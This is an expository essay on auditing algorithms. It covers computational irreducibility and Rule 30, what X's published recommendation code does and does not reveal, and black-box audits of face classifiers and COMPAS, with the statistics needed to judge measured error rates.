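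The proof resembles that of the halting problem. It uses a program D that takes the text of any program p and runs p on that text for about n² steps. If p finishes with a yes-or-no answer, D gives the opposite one. Any program that always finished within that time would therefore give a different answer from D when run on its own text, so no program that fast can compute what D computes. D takes slightly longer than n² steps because simulating another program adds overhead.

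Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can build a general-purpose simulator much faster than the programs it simulates. No single auditing tool can therefore find the exact output of every program on every input much faster than running the program would. This is the firmest version of the argument for running programs, but like Rice's theorem, it doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular programs, and Rule 90 has an excellent one. To apply the theorem to Rule 30 or to a neural network, someone would have to prove a lower bound for that case. Wolfram acknowledges that such proofs are always very hard and that almost all the known bounds are weak.

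### From irreducibility to auditing

Wolfram (2026) returned to the subject in July with *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, an essay that traces the deepest kind of software bug to irreducibility. If nobody can know for certain what a program will do in a given case without running it, unexpected behaviour is always possible. He extends this argument to neural networks, which he thinks training assembles from "lumps of irreducible computation". He compares the networks to trained wild animals and does not expect anyone to be sure of anything about them.

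He does not put forward a theory of auditing, but his remarks suggest this argument:

1. Some processes are computationally irreducible, so nobody can find their results with substantially less work than carrying them out.
2. A trained neural network is one of these processes.
3. Auditors want to know what outputs the network gives.
4. Therefore, auditors must run the deployed network, and reading its code or weights is no substitute.

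The time hierarchy theorem supports the claim that irreducible processes exist, at least in the sense that some problems have no large shortcut. The other steps in the argument have much weaker support.

### One forward pass

The formal definition of irreducibility is hard to apply to a neural network because it concerns how work grows with n. A fixed network with inputs of a fixed size has no n, and each forward pass takes about the same amount of work, roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight in the simplest designs. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that for any single finite computation, the fastest program is one that prints the answer.

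A looser version of the claim is that nobody can find a network's output with far fewer operations than a forward pass takes. This has not been proved for trained networks in general, and it is false for some. In the two-unit network that computes exclusive-or, the sum of the inputs is enough to give the output. Engineers also remove weights from large networks, or train small networks to imitate them, often with little loss of accuracy. These inexact copies predict most of the original's outputs with less computation.

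Even if the claim is true, predicting the exact output for one input takes about as much computation as one run, which is so little that it is hardly an obstacle for an auditor. Nor is irreducibility a reason to prefer black-box access, since someone who has the weights can carry out the forward pass on their own computer with the same amount of arithmetic as on the company's. Disputes over audits are mostly about who may do this work and with what materials, which irreducibility does not address.

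### Averages and guarantees

Auditors usually want an average or a guarantee, not a single output. If every exact output requires a full run, checking all of a network's inputs one by one is infeasible, so irreducibility is at least as much of a problem for testing a network as for reading its code.

Wolfram illustrates how testing fails with Turing machines, minimal computers that read and write symbols on a tape. One machine with four internal states correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62, but turns 63 into 72. In his experience, simple programs sometimes produce surprises like this only after millions or even trillions of cases.

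The argument also has to assume that averages and guarantees are as hard to obtain as individual outputs, and Rule 30 is a counterexample to that assumption.

If each cell in the first row is an independent fair coin toss, then every cell in every later row is 1 with probability exactly ½. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) presents this as a theorem. The theorem is true and has a short correct proof, but the paper's proof relies on a false lemma, that a fair bit XORed with any other bit gives a fair bit, even if the other bit depends on it. A bit XORed with itself is a counterexample, because the result is always 0.

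The proof starts by running Rule 30 sideways. Because XOR undoes itself, the rule also gives

left = new XOR (centre OR right).

A block of k new cells depends on k + 2 old ones. For any given new block, the two rightmost old cells can be chosen in four ways, and the sideways rule then determines the other old cells one at a time. Each possible new block therefore comes from exactly 4 of the 2^(k+2) equally likely old blocks, so it has probability 1/2^k. The new row is therefore also a series of fair coin tosses, and the same reasoning applies to every later row.

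We therefore know the average for row one million without running the rule, although nobody knows a fast way to find an individual cell in that row. The result relies on the start being random, much as a refusal rate depends on who applies. For a start with a single 1, the long-run share of ones in the centre column is one of the unsolved prize questions.

Researchers have also proved guarantees about Rule 30's behaviour. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two of its columns can both become periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proves that if the starting row contains at least one 1 but only finitely many, no column ever becomes constant. The proof also uses the sideways rule. If a column stayed at 1 from some row on, the column to its left would have to stay at 1 XOR (1 OR right) = 0, so it is enough to exclude a column of 0s. Condrey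 shows that for a column to stay at 0 for ever, the cells to its left must eventually have 1s at every odd distance, without end, which is impossible because a row that grew from finitely many 1s contains only finitely many.

The proof covers infinitely many starting rows and an unlimited number of steps, which nobody could check by running the rule. Condrey also gives an exact limit on how long the centre cell can keep its first value. If all the 1s in the starting row lie within w cells of the centre, the limit is w + 2 rows, counting the starting row. The proof does not win the prize because it leaves open whether the column could end up alternating between 0 and 1.

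Even some exact values have shortcuts. The number of 1s at the right-hand end of each row runs 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6, a sequence that Rowland (2006) studied in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*. Each number depends only on how many times 2 divides the row number plus one. Since 1,000 is divisible by 8 but not by 16, row 999 ends in exactly six 1s. This pattern helps little near the middle. According to *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler*, the 54th diagonal from the right-hand edge repeats only after 4,194,304 rows.

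Wolfram holds that every irreducible system has some such shortcuts, which he calls pockets of computational reducibility. In the essay on bugs, he gives an automaton that doubles the length of a block of cells. Its running time fluctuates, apparently at random, around nine steps per cell. He can still prove that it always finishes, because the boundary around the complicated region keeps moving inwards unless the pattern inside dies out, and the rule inside prevents that. He has run another automaton that looks much the same on blocks of up to 100,000 cells without a failure, but he has no proof that it always works. An auditor therefore cannot tell from irreducibility alone whether the property they care about falls into one of these pockets.

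### Wolfram's doubts about proof

Wolfram is less hopeful about proofs than his examples seem to warrant. He writes that trying to prove a Turing machine correct gives no fundamental advantage over running it, since either could take an unlimited amount of work. He is right about the search, because nobody knows in advance how long finding a proof or a bug will take. But a proof can rule out bugs, which running the machine can't do. Wolfram reports that 17 two-state machines correctly add 1 to every number, and that his method can prove this for all of them.

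He also argues that if people could completely foresee what a program will do, there would be no point in running it. The argument is persuasive about complete foresight, but a guarantee requires much less. A programmer can prove that a sorting program puts every list in order and still need to run it to sort a particular list. Similarly, a proof about a neural network could rule out a dangerous output without predicting which of the permitted outputs the network will give.

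Wolfram may be right to suspect that neural networks have few useful pockets of this kind, but he gives no proof. The way to find out is to try predicting particular properties of particular networks. Researchers have obtained guarantees for a small aircraft network from its weights, and have estimated the average output of random networks without running them.

### Looser standards of prediction

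Mark Bedau and other philosophers have used irreducibility to define *emergence*, the appearance of large-scale behaviour that nobody could have predicted from a system's parts. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that irreducibility rules out prediction only by the strictest standards, which require it to work in every case, over unlimited time or with perfect precision. People call eclipses and tomorrow's weather predictable even though no science meets those standards.

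Part of the objection is that computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they measure time, so a process can be irreducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's definition even if another program always gets the answer in half the time. The objection also concerns how much detail a prediction must include. Two physicists, Israeli and Goldenfeld, merged neighbouring cells of complicated automata into larger blocks and found that much simpler rules could describe the result. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility disappears when a system is viewed in less detail.

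That conclusion is too broad. In one of the paper's examples, a coarse view of Rule 110, a rule capable of any computation, can follow Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0. This coarse view is easy to predict largely because it discards most of what was interesting about Rule 110. A coarse view is useful only if it keeps the feature that someone wants to know about.

For an auditor, the strength of the objection depends on the question. It is very strong for someone estimating a refusal rate to within a percentage point, who already accepts an imperfect answer. A forecaster who is right about 95 per cent of a model's decisions could also be useful, and *Setting the Demons Loose* describes scoring methods that reward forecasters for being accurate without being overconfident. But the remaining 5 per cent may include the rare failures that worry a safety engineer most, and a looser standard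 of prediction does not help with those.

### Long chains of steps and a changing world

Irreducibility is a bigger problem for models that work in many steps. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. The number of passes, which plays the role of n here, grows with the length of the answer.

Suppose someone asks a model to write out the rows of Rule 30 and report the middle cell of row n. If the model could do this correctly for every n, a fast way of predicting its answers would also be a shortcut for Rule 30. Real models make mistakes and can handle only a limited amount of text, so this can hold only up to some n. Within that limit, an auditor can easily predict that the answer will be 0 or 1, but may have no better way to find out which than to run the model.

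The same applies to an AI agent that takes thousands of actions, each depending on the results of the last. To find out what it does at the end of a long task, an auditor may have to run the whole task in a test environment, and this is often the practical choice. The auditor might still guarantee some things without running the model, for instance by proving that the software around it blocks every payment above a certain amount.

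Systems that interact with the public pose another problem, which people sometimes confuse with irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye distinguish processes that take too long to predict from chaotic ones, in which tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until the forecast is useless. The rules may be clear in both cases, but faster computers help only if the starting conditions are known. A recommendation system's output next month depends on posts nobody has written yet and on how millions of users respond. Neither reading its weights nor running the model today provides that information.

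## The published recommendation code of Twitter and X

The social network X has published several versions of its recommendation code since 2023, when it was still called Twitter. Since then, outsiders have read the code, and researchers have run experiments on the feed itself.

The first release, on 31 March 2023, covered much of the code behind For You, the default feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. Elon Musk, the owner, promised that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer (2026) quote that promise in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, but conclude that a later version of the code shows an auditor where to look, not what the system does.

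Twitter's announcement gave reason to doubt that the published code was enough to predict the algorithm's behaviour. Twitter released training code but, citing users' safety and privacy, withheld the training data and the model weights, which encode the rule that training produced. It also left out the code that recommends advertisements.

### How the ranking works

Each time someone opened For You, according to a description by Twitter's engineers, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user followed and half from accounts the user didn't. A neural network with about 48 million weights then predicted the chance that this user would react to each candidate in each of ten ways, such as liking it, retweeting it or replying. The system combined the ten chances into a score:

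score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Here p is the predicted chance of a reaction and w is its *reaction weight*, which the company chooses. (The network's own weights come from training.) The system sorted posts by score, then applied filters and adjustments to keep the feed varied.

The reaction weights were not in the main code either. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the code held only placeholders of 0.0, and the real values were in a separate repository. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights after an early revision as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Reporting a post had a weight of about −369, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

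Suppose the system has to rank a holiday photo and a political argument for one user. The chances below are made up, and the example leaves out the other six reactions.

| Reaction | Reaction weight | Chance (photo) | Chance (argument) | Points (photo) | Points (argument) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Retweet | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.270 |
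| Report | −369 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | −0.004 | −0.074 |
| Score | | | | 0.160 | 0.236 |

The argument comes first, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo. If the network had put the chance of a report at 5 in 10,000 instead of 2 in 10,000, the argument would have scored about 0.13 and the photo would have come first, even with the same code and reaction weights. The order depends on a difference of only 3 in 10,000 in one predicted chance. That chance depends on the network's weights and the user's history, and Twitter released neither.

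The formula multiplies each reaction's weight by its predicted chance, so people shouldn't use the weights alone to equate a reply with a number of likes. In the table's example, a reply has 27 times the weight of a like, yet the photo earns nearly twice as many points from likes as from replies because likes are much more common. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* equates one reply that the post's author engages with, which had a weight of 75, with 150 likes. That would be right only if the formula counted reactions that had already happened.

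### What readers learned in 2023

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, went through the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. He thought the reaction weights were the most important part of it, because no major platform had published its formula before. Twitter put a large negative weight on the chance that a user would click "not interested", so users could improve their feeds by clicking it. Judging by the weights, Twitter also did not reward posts merely for making people pause while scrolling. Narayanan thought this was good, since people pause over trashy posts they would never share.

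A boost for paying subscribers was visible in the code itself, which multiplied the scores of Twitter Blue members' posts by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Twitter had advertised priority for subscribers' replies but had not mentioned this larger advantage for their ordinary posts.

Readers could not work out even from this plain rule how many more people would see a subscriber's posts. Doubling a score may lift a post from 900th place to 700th, where still nobody sees it, or from 12th to 3rd. Early readers may also like the post, which changes later predictions. Narayanan concluded that the gain in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post, and that only Twitter could know, if it had run the experiment.

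His list of what outsiders could not learn is longer. They could not run the models, so they could not find out why a user saw a certain tweet or why the system amplified one kind of content over another. Twitter had not released even the training code for the classifiers that detect most kinds of rule-breaking, though it increasingly demoted borderline posts without telling anyone. He also argued that data matters far more than code here, because two models with different designs but the same training data will usually behave more alike than two models with the same design but different data.

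One early reaction to the release, collected in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, says that a like gave a post a thirtyfold boost and a reply none, which is roughly the reverse of the published reaction weights. Other readers noticed labels such as "author_is_elon" and assumed that Twitter gave Musk's posts special treatment. But a label can be there only for counting, so its name doesn't show whether the ranking uses it.

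*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) says that the 2023 release made the ranking system "publicly auditable". That is fair for the order of the steps and for rules like the subscriber boost, but it overstates how auditable the ranking itself is, as the example of the photo and the argument shows.

### An audit of the 2025 code

X added about 65,000 lines to the same repository in a single update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer audited the resulting code, roughly 615,000 lines. They started from the code that assembles the finished timeline and traced each decision back until they either found its origin in the repository or were led outside it. They also checked whether the live feed could reach each piece of code.

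The repository still contained three older pipelines that the feed no longer used, and these referred to 36 settings that the July 2023 version had defined but the 2025 version did not. Without that check, a reader could have reported these settings as secret, or claimed that X was still running a feature it had dropped.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depended on something X had not released. All 30 reaction weights defaulted to 0.0, and the models that predicted the reactions ran on outside servers. Grok, the language model from Musk's AI company, could now label posts as spam, violent or "low quality", and filters could remove posts based on those labels, but nothing in the release defined them. The switches for this labelling and filtering were off by default, and only X knew how it had set them in production.

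One of Grok's labels recorded a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label was only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer confirmed that no released filter, model or adjustment used it. This finding would be hard to get by testing the system from outside, but it applies only to the released code. The system could also log how many posts of each leaning it had shown to each user, and the audit could not determine what unreleased services did with those logs.

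By 2025 the subscriber boost was gone, but paid status was one of the inputs to the neural network, which might raise or lower a post's score because of it. Anyone could read the 2023 multipliers, 4 and 2, in the published code. Any effect that replaced them was in the network's weights, and even X's engineers would have had to run tests to measure it.

### The 2026 releases

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. PPC Land (2026) reported this as the complete source code, and Musk promised an update every four weeks. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and said it gave the false impression that outsiders could audit the feed. X had removed the reaction weights "for security reasons", so in that respect it disclosed less than in 2023. Mohsen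 Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data may itself be biased.

Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz complained, correctly, that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. He also told Engadget that the 2023 version had scored posts by their actual likes and shares. According to Twitter, that version used predictions of how likely each was, as the later version did.

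X answered some of these complaints within months. Its README of 15 May (X, 2026) describes a trained two-layer "mini" version of Phoenix, the ranking model, with which anyone could run the whole process from finding candidate posts to ranking them. The README also says that X had removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb from the system, leaving a Grok-based network to work out what is relevant from each user's past behaviour. A public trained model is an advance for auditors, but tests on the mini version do not show how the larger live model behaves.

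X restored the reaction weights to its published code on 13 August, along with code for filtering posts, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Pensler reported the next day, in *Auf GitHub*, that the release included the filters for problematic content. X also introduced a tool that shows people any labels limiting the visibility of their posts. The company told Social Media Today that this would let people "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach".

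JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like still had a weight of 0.5, but the weight of a reply had fallen to 5 and that of a report had changed to −234. Each predicted second of viewing now added 0.004, so X did reward posts for holding people's attention. Narayanan had been glad to find no such reward in 2023. If the photo and the argument had the same predicted chances as before, and a retweet still counted 1, a reader could now work out that the photo would score 0.128 and the argument 0.093, reversing their order. The reaction weights are therefore well worth publishing, even though auditors can't predict a ranking from them alone.

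Some of the rules in the August code apply whatever the network predicts. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, a third 43.75 per cent, and later ones at least 25 per cent. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score and must pass 26 more visibility checks than posts from followed accounts. If a user refreshes the feed within three minutes, the system may reuse the posts it has already scored. Testers watching the feed from outside would struggle to discover these rules, let alone the exact numbers.

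They would also struggle to keep up with the changes, as readers do. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" moved in four steps from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December, and that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. The newest code could cancel the points a post earns from predicted replies if Grok judged that the post was fishing for replies. The last switch for this was not public, so Mick could only guess that it was on. Mick and JOPR read the code with AI, and Bekavac and Mayer used Claude to trace references between files, so the code's length is less of an obstacle than in 2023.

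Readers also have to trust that X runs the published code, because even a flawless reading of the repository can't confirm it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 that outside reviewers would check this.

### Experiments on the live feed

Some people measured what the feed did instead of reading its code. Twitter ran the largest such experiment. From 2016 the company kept a random group of nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár and colleagues (2022) used this group to measure how much more likely a set of tweets was to reach people through the algorithmic feed than through the chronological one. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

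Random assignment makes this result convincing, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in their politics. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a cheaper design in which AI agents run accounts that each browse both feeds. This removes differences between accounts, but what an agent does in one feed may change what X shows it in the other.

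In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. They asked users about the posts the algorithm showed them and the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Ranking by users' stated preferences instead reduced the angry and hostile content, though it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with.

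Between July and September 2023, a few months after the first code release, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

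Turning the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other side did not detectably change. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

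Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after switching the algorithm off. Posts that participants captured with a browser extension showed that the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news outlets.

The effects on political opinions were between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, described them to PsyPost as small by the usual conventions, though they appeared after only seven weeks. About 15 per cent of participants did not report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time, which probably reduced the measured effects. A more serious limitation is that X has since replaced the ranking system, so the 2026 feed may not have the same effects.

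### What the weights would have added

An auditor could not have obtained any of these findings from the model's weights alone, because a ranking also needs posts and users' histories as inputs. With a large sample of those, an auditor could have obtained most of the results about content without involving live users. They could have ranked the same posts once with the model and once by time, then counted how many conservative, hostile or mainstream news posts reached the top of each list. The auditor would still have had to run the model, but could have done so on their own computer in far less than seven weeks.

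The answer would have been approximate, because the feed changes its own inputs. After a month on the algorithmic feed, a user follows different accounts and has liked different posts, so a comparison based on users' histories from the first day would miss part of the difference that Huszár and colleagues measured.

Researchers had to study users to learn their opinions and preferences. No model of clicks and replies contains a user's opinion of the Trump investigations, and Milli and colleagues had to ask their participants which posts they wanted because predicted engagement does not measure preference. The need to study users is even clearer in the finding that turning the algorithm off had no effect. That result seems to depend on which accounts people chose to keep following, and an auditor could have had every number in X's system in July 2023 without knowing those choices.

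Code is more useful than outside testing for finding causes within the system. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared how often posts by 436 German politicians appeared in the default feed with how often the politicians posted. The far-right AfD was over-represented. Its posts attracted more engagement, but that did not explain the whole gap, and the study attributes the rest to unknown factors related to party. Outside testing could not show whether these factors arose in selecting posts to rank, predicting users' reactions or making a later adjustment.

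Someone with the model could take a post, change only one input, such as the author's paid status, and measure how much the score changed. Bekavac and Mayer propose this test for the blue checkmark, as something researchers could request under EU law. It would isolate the checkmark's effect on the score, which neither code readings nor experiments on users have done yet.

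## Face classifiers audited through their public interfaces

Unlike X, which published at least part of its code, the companies that sold face-analysis software in 2017 published neither code nor weights, and did not document what data they had trained on. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three of these companies' products by submitting photographs and recording the outputs.

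The audited classifiers were products of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each took a photograph of a face and returned "male" or "female". In April and May 2017 the auditors tested them through the public interfaces available to app developers, so they had only black-box access.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected their own test photographs because an existing set included few women with darker skin. That set, a US government collection called IJB-A, covered 500 public figures, of whom 79.6 per cent had lighter skin and only 4.4 per cent, or 22 people, were women with darker skin. The new set contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick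 scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. The auditors called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They took each person's sex from names, titles and appearance, and used two categories because the products did.

The table gives the error rates they found, in per cent. They describe products that the companies have since replaced or withdrawn.

| Group | Faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
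|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

The table's error rate for women should be read as the share of women's faces that the system got wrong, because the paper's figures agree with one another only on that reading. The paper instead defines the rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which for women would be the share of "female" answers that were wrong.

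The overall error rates depend heavily on who is in the photographs. If Microsoft's system had made mistakes at the same rates for each group on a set with IJB-A's proportions, its overall error would have been 2.2 per cent instead of 6.3, and IBM's would have been 5.1 instead of 12.1, with no change to either system's weights. Measuring an error rate also requires someone to decide the correct answers, which are not in the weights.

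### How precise a measured rate is

Suppose a system gets a share p of some group's faces wrong, and an auditor tests n faces drawn independently from that group. The measured rate will differ from p by chance. The typical size of the difference, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

In about 95 per cent of samples, the measured error rate falls within two standard errors of the true one. For IBM's result on darker-skinned women, the standard error is √(0.347 × 0.653/271), or 2.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lay between 29 and 40 per cent. IBM's error rate was 34 points higher for these women than for lighter-skinned men, a gap of about twelve standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain. But IBM's and Face++'s rates for darker-skinned women differ by only 0.2 points, which is less than one face in a sample of 271.

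The n in the formula is the number of faces in the group, so a large test set helps little if the group is a small part of it. With the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, the standard error would have been about 10 points, and a measured rate of 35 per cent would have been compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14 to 55 per cent. An auditor drawing people in IJB-A's proportions would need about 6,200 people to find 271 such women. Sampling each group separately, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, takes far fewer people, and the auditor can then weight the results if an overall rate is needed.

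The standard error measures only chance variation. Parliamentary portraits have even lighting, a steady pose and a neutral or smiling face, and Buolamwini and Gebru call them an "optimistic sample". They expected more errors on everyday photographs, but a test on portraits can't measure how many more.

The test also could not fully explain the errors. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so poor photographs might have caused the errors. To check, the auditors looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and parliament had members of every skin type. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 23.8 and 36.0 per cent. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, but several other explanations remain. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man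 or a woman, that were rare in the training data, which they could not see. An auditor who could query the systems further might have edited the photographs to change only skin tone.

### When nothing goes wrong

Microsoft's system made no mistakes on the 27 lighter-skinned women in the South African portraits. With p set to zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but 27 faces are too few to show that the system is perfect, so a different calculation is needed.

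If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 27 faces, the bound is about 11 per cent. IBM's results show why it has to be so high. Its system also made no mistakes on these 27 women, yet it misclassified 7.1 per cent of lighter-skinned women across all six countries. A system with that error rate would classify 27 faces without a mistake about one time in seven. Similarly, Microsoft's perfect score on 385 lighter-skinned men is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.8 per cent, the same rate as Face++, which made three mistakes.

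The rule matters most for products that people use on a huge scale. After ten thousand clean runs, the failure rate could still be 0.03 per cent, or 30,000 failures a day in a product used 100 million times a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, a tester would need 300 million clean runs.

Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, give a few hundred queries as a typical audit budget. They say that if N queries reveal no violation, the violation rate is typically below 1/N. That bound is too low for 95 per cent confidence, because a system with a true rate of 1/N would pass such an audit 37 per cent of the time.

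The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Frames from the same video are not independent, so testing a thousand of them is closer to one run than to a thousand.

### The follow-up audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the products on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error had also fallen. Amazon and Kairos, a smaller firm, were not in the first audit and did worse on this group, with error rates of 31.37 and 22.50 per cent respectively.

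These results suggest that publishing companies' names with their error rates pressures them to improve. They don't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and both might have been improving just as fast without being named. The new versions may also have improved more on portraits like these than on other photographs. The auditors had not given the companies the images, but the first paper described the set well enough for someone to build a similar one.

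IBM had run its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, whereas the follow-up audit found 16.97 per cent. Much of the difference probably arose because IBM counted only the answers to which its system gave a confidence score above 99 per cent, while the auditors counted every answer. An app that discards uncertain answers would make fewer mistakes than one that uses them all, even if both had identical weights. Auditors therefore have to use the same settings as the deployed system to predict how it will behave.

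### Past outputs only

Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, the reporters who investigated the COMPAS risk scores could not choose their inputs. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they used a public-records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. They then matched the scores to later arrests by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

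Among defendants whom the police did not re-arrest within two years, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45 per cent) had received a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent). The gap is about 13 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The argument was over what the gap meant. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, used different measures to argue that the scores were unbiased. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) recounts how the dispute prompted proofs that some popular definitions of fairness can't all hold at once.

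ProPublica's counts, taken from past outputs, are enough to apply the formula given earlier for the false-positive rate. In this sample, the police re-arrested 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones. That difference accounts for 15 to 17 points of the 21-point gap, depending on which group's other values are held fixed. Most of the rest arises because the tool gave medium or high scores to 72 per cent of the black defendants who were later re-arrested, but to only 52 per cent of the white ones.

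They are much less useful for working out how the tool produced its scores. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret. According to ProPublica, the tool drew on 137 questions, none of which asked about race. The reporters used a statistical model to compare defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history, and found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

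Northpointe's documentation for COMPAS, its tool for predicting recidivism, described a formula in which age had a straight-line effect. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested this by looking at the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history. If the documentation was right, these scores should have fallen on a straight line, but they fell on a curve that was steepest for the young. After subtracting the curve, the researchers found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race.

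They also write that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. That isn't quite right, because ProPublica's published model sorted people into three age bands. But the bands have a similar weakness, since the middle one treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age.

Neither side could settle the matter from old scores, because the data lacked the answers about work, education and drug use. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the tool's designers could verify their reconstruction. Someone with query access could have entered one defendant's answers fifty times, changing only the age, and plotted how the score changed in an afternoon. The tool never asked for race, but they could have varied the answers most closely associated with it.

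### What queries add in theory

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical argument for letting auditors send queries. In its hypothetical example, a medical board audits a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving five years. The board can't check a 70 per cent prediction against one patient, who either survives or doesn't. Instead, it receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or simulated from the program's own predictions, so that a patient with a 70 per cent prediction "survives" in 70 per cent of simulations. The program passes if the board can't tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated.

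More exactly, let A be any test from an agreed set, i a patient, o* the real outcome and õ the simulated one. The program passes if, for every such test,

|Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. Dwork and colleagues define four versions, which differ in what else the board may use:

- *No access*: only the files and outcomes.
- *Sample access*: also the program's prediction for each patient in the files.
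- *Oracle access*: also the right to query the program about any patient, including invented ones.
- *Code access*: also the program's full implementation, which for a learned model would include the weights.

ProPublica had something like sample access to COMPAS, and Buolamwini and Gebru had oracle access to the face classifiers.

With sample access, a fairly simple program can always pass, however complicated the disease is. If each of the board's tests is a circuit of size s, a program of size roughly s/ε² is enough. Such a program may be wrong about many patients in ways the board cannot detect. With oracle access, Dwork and colleagues show that in some cases no comparably simple program can pass. Their proof assumes that certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe.

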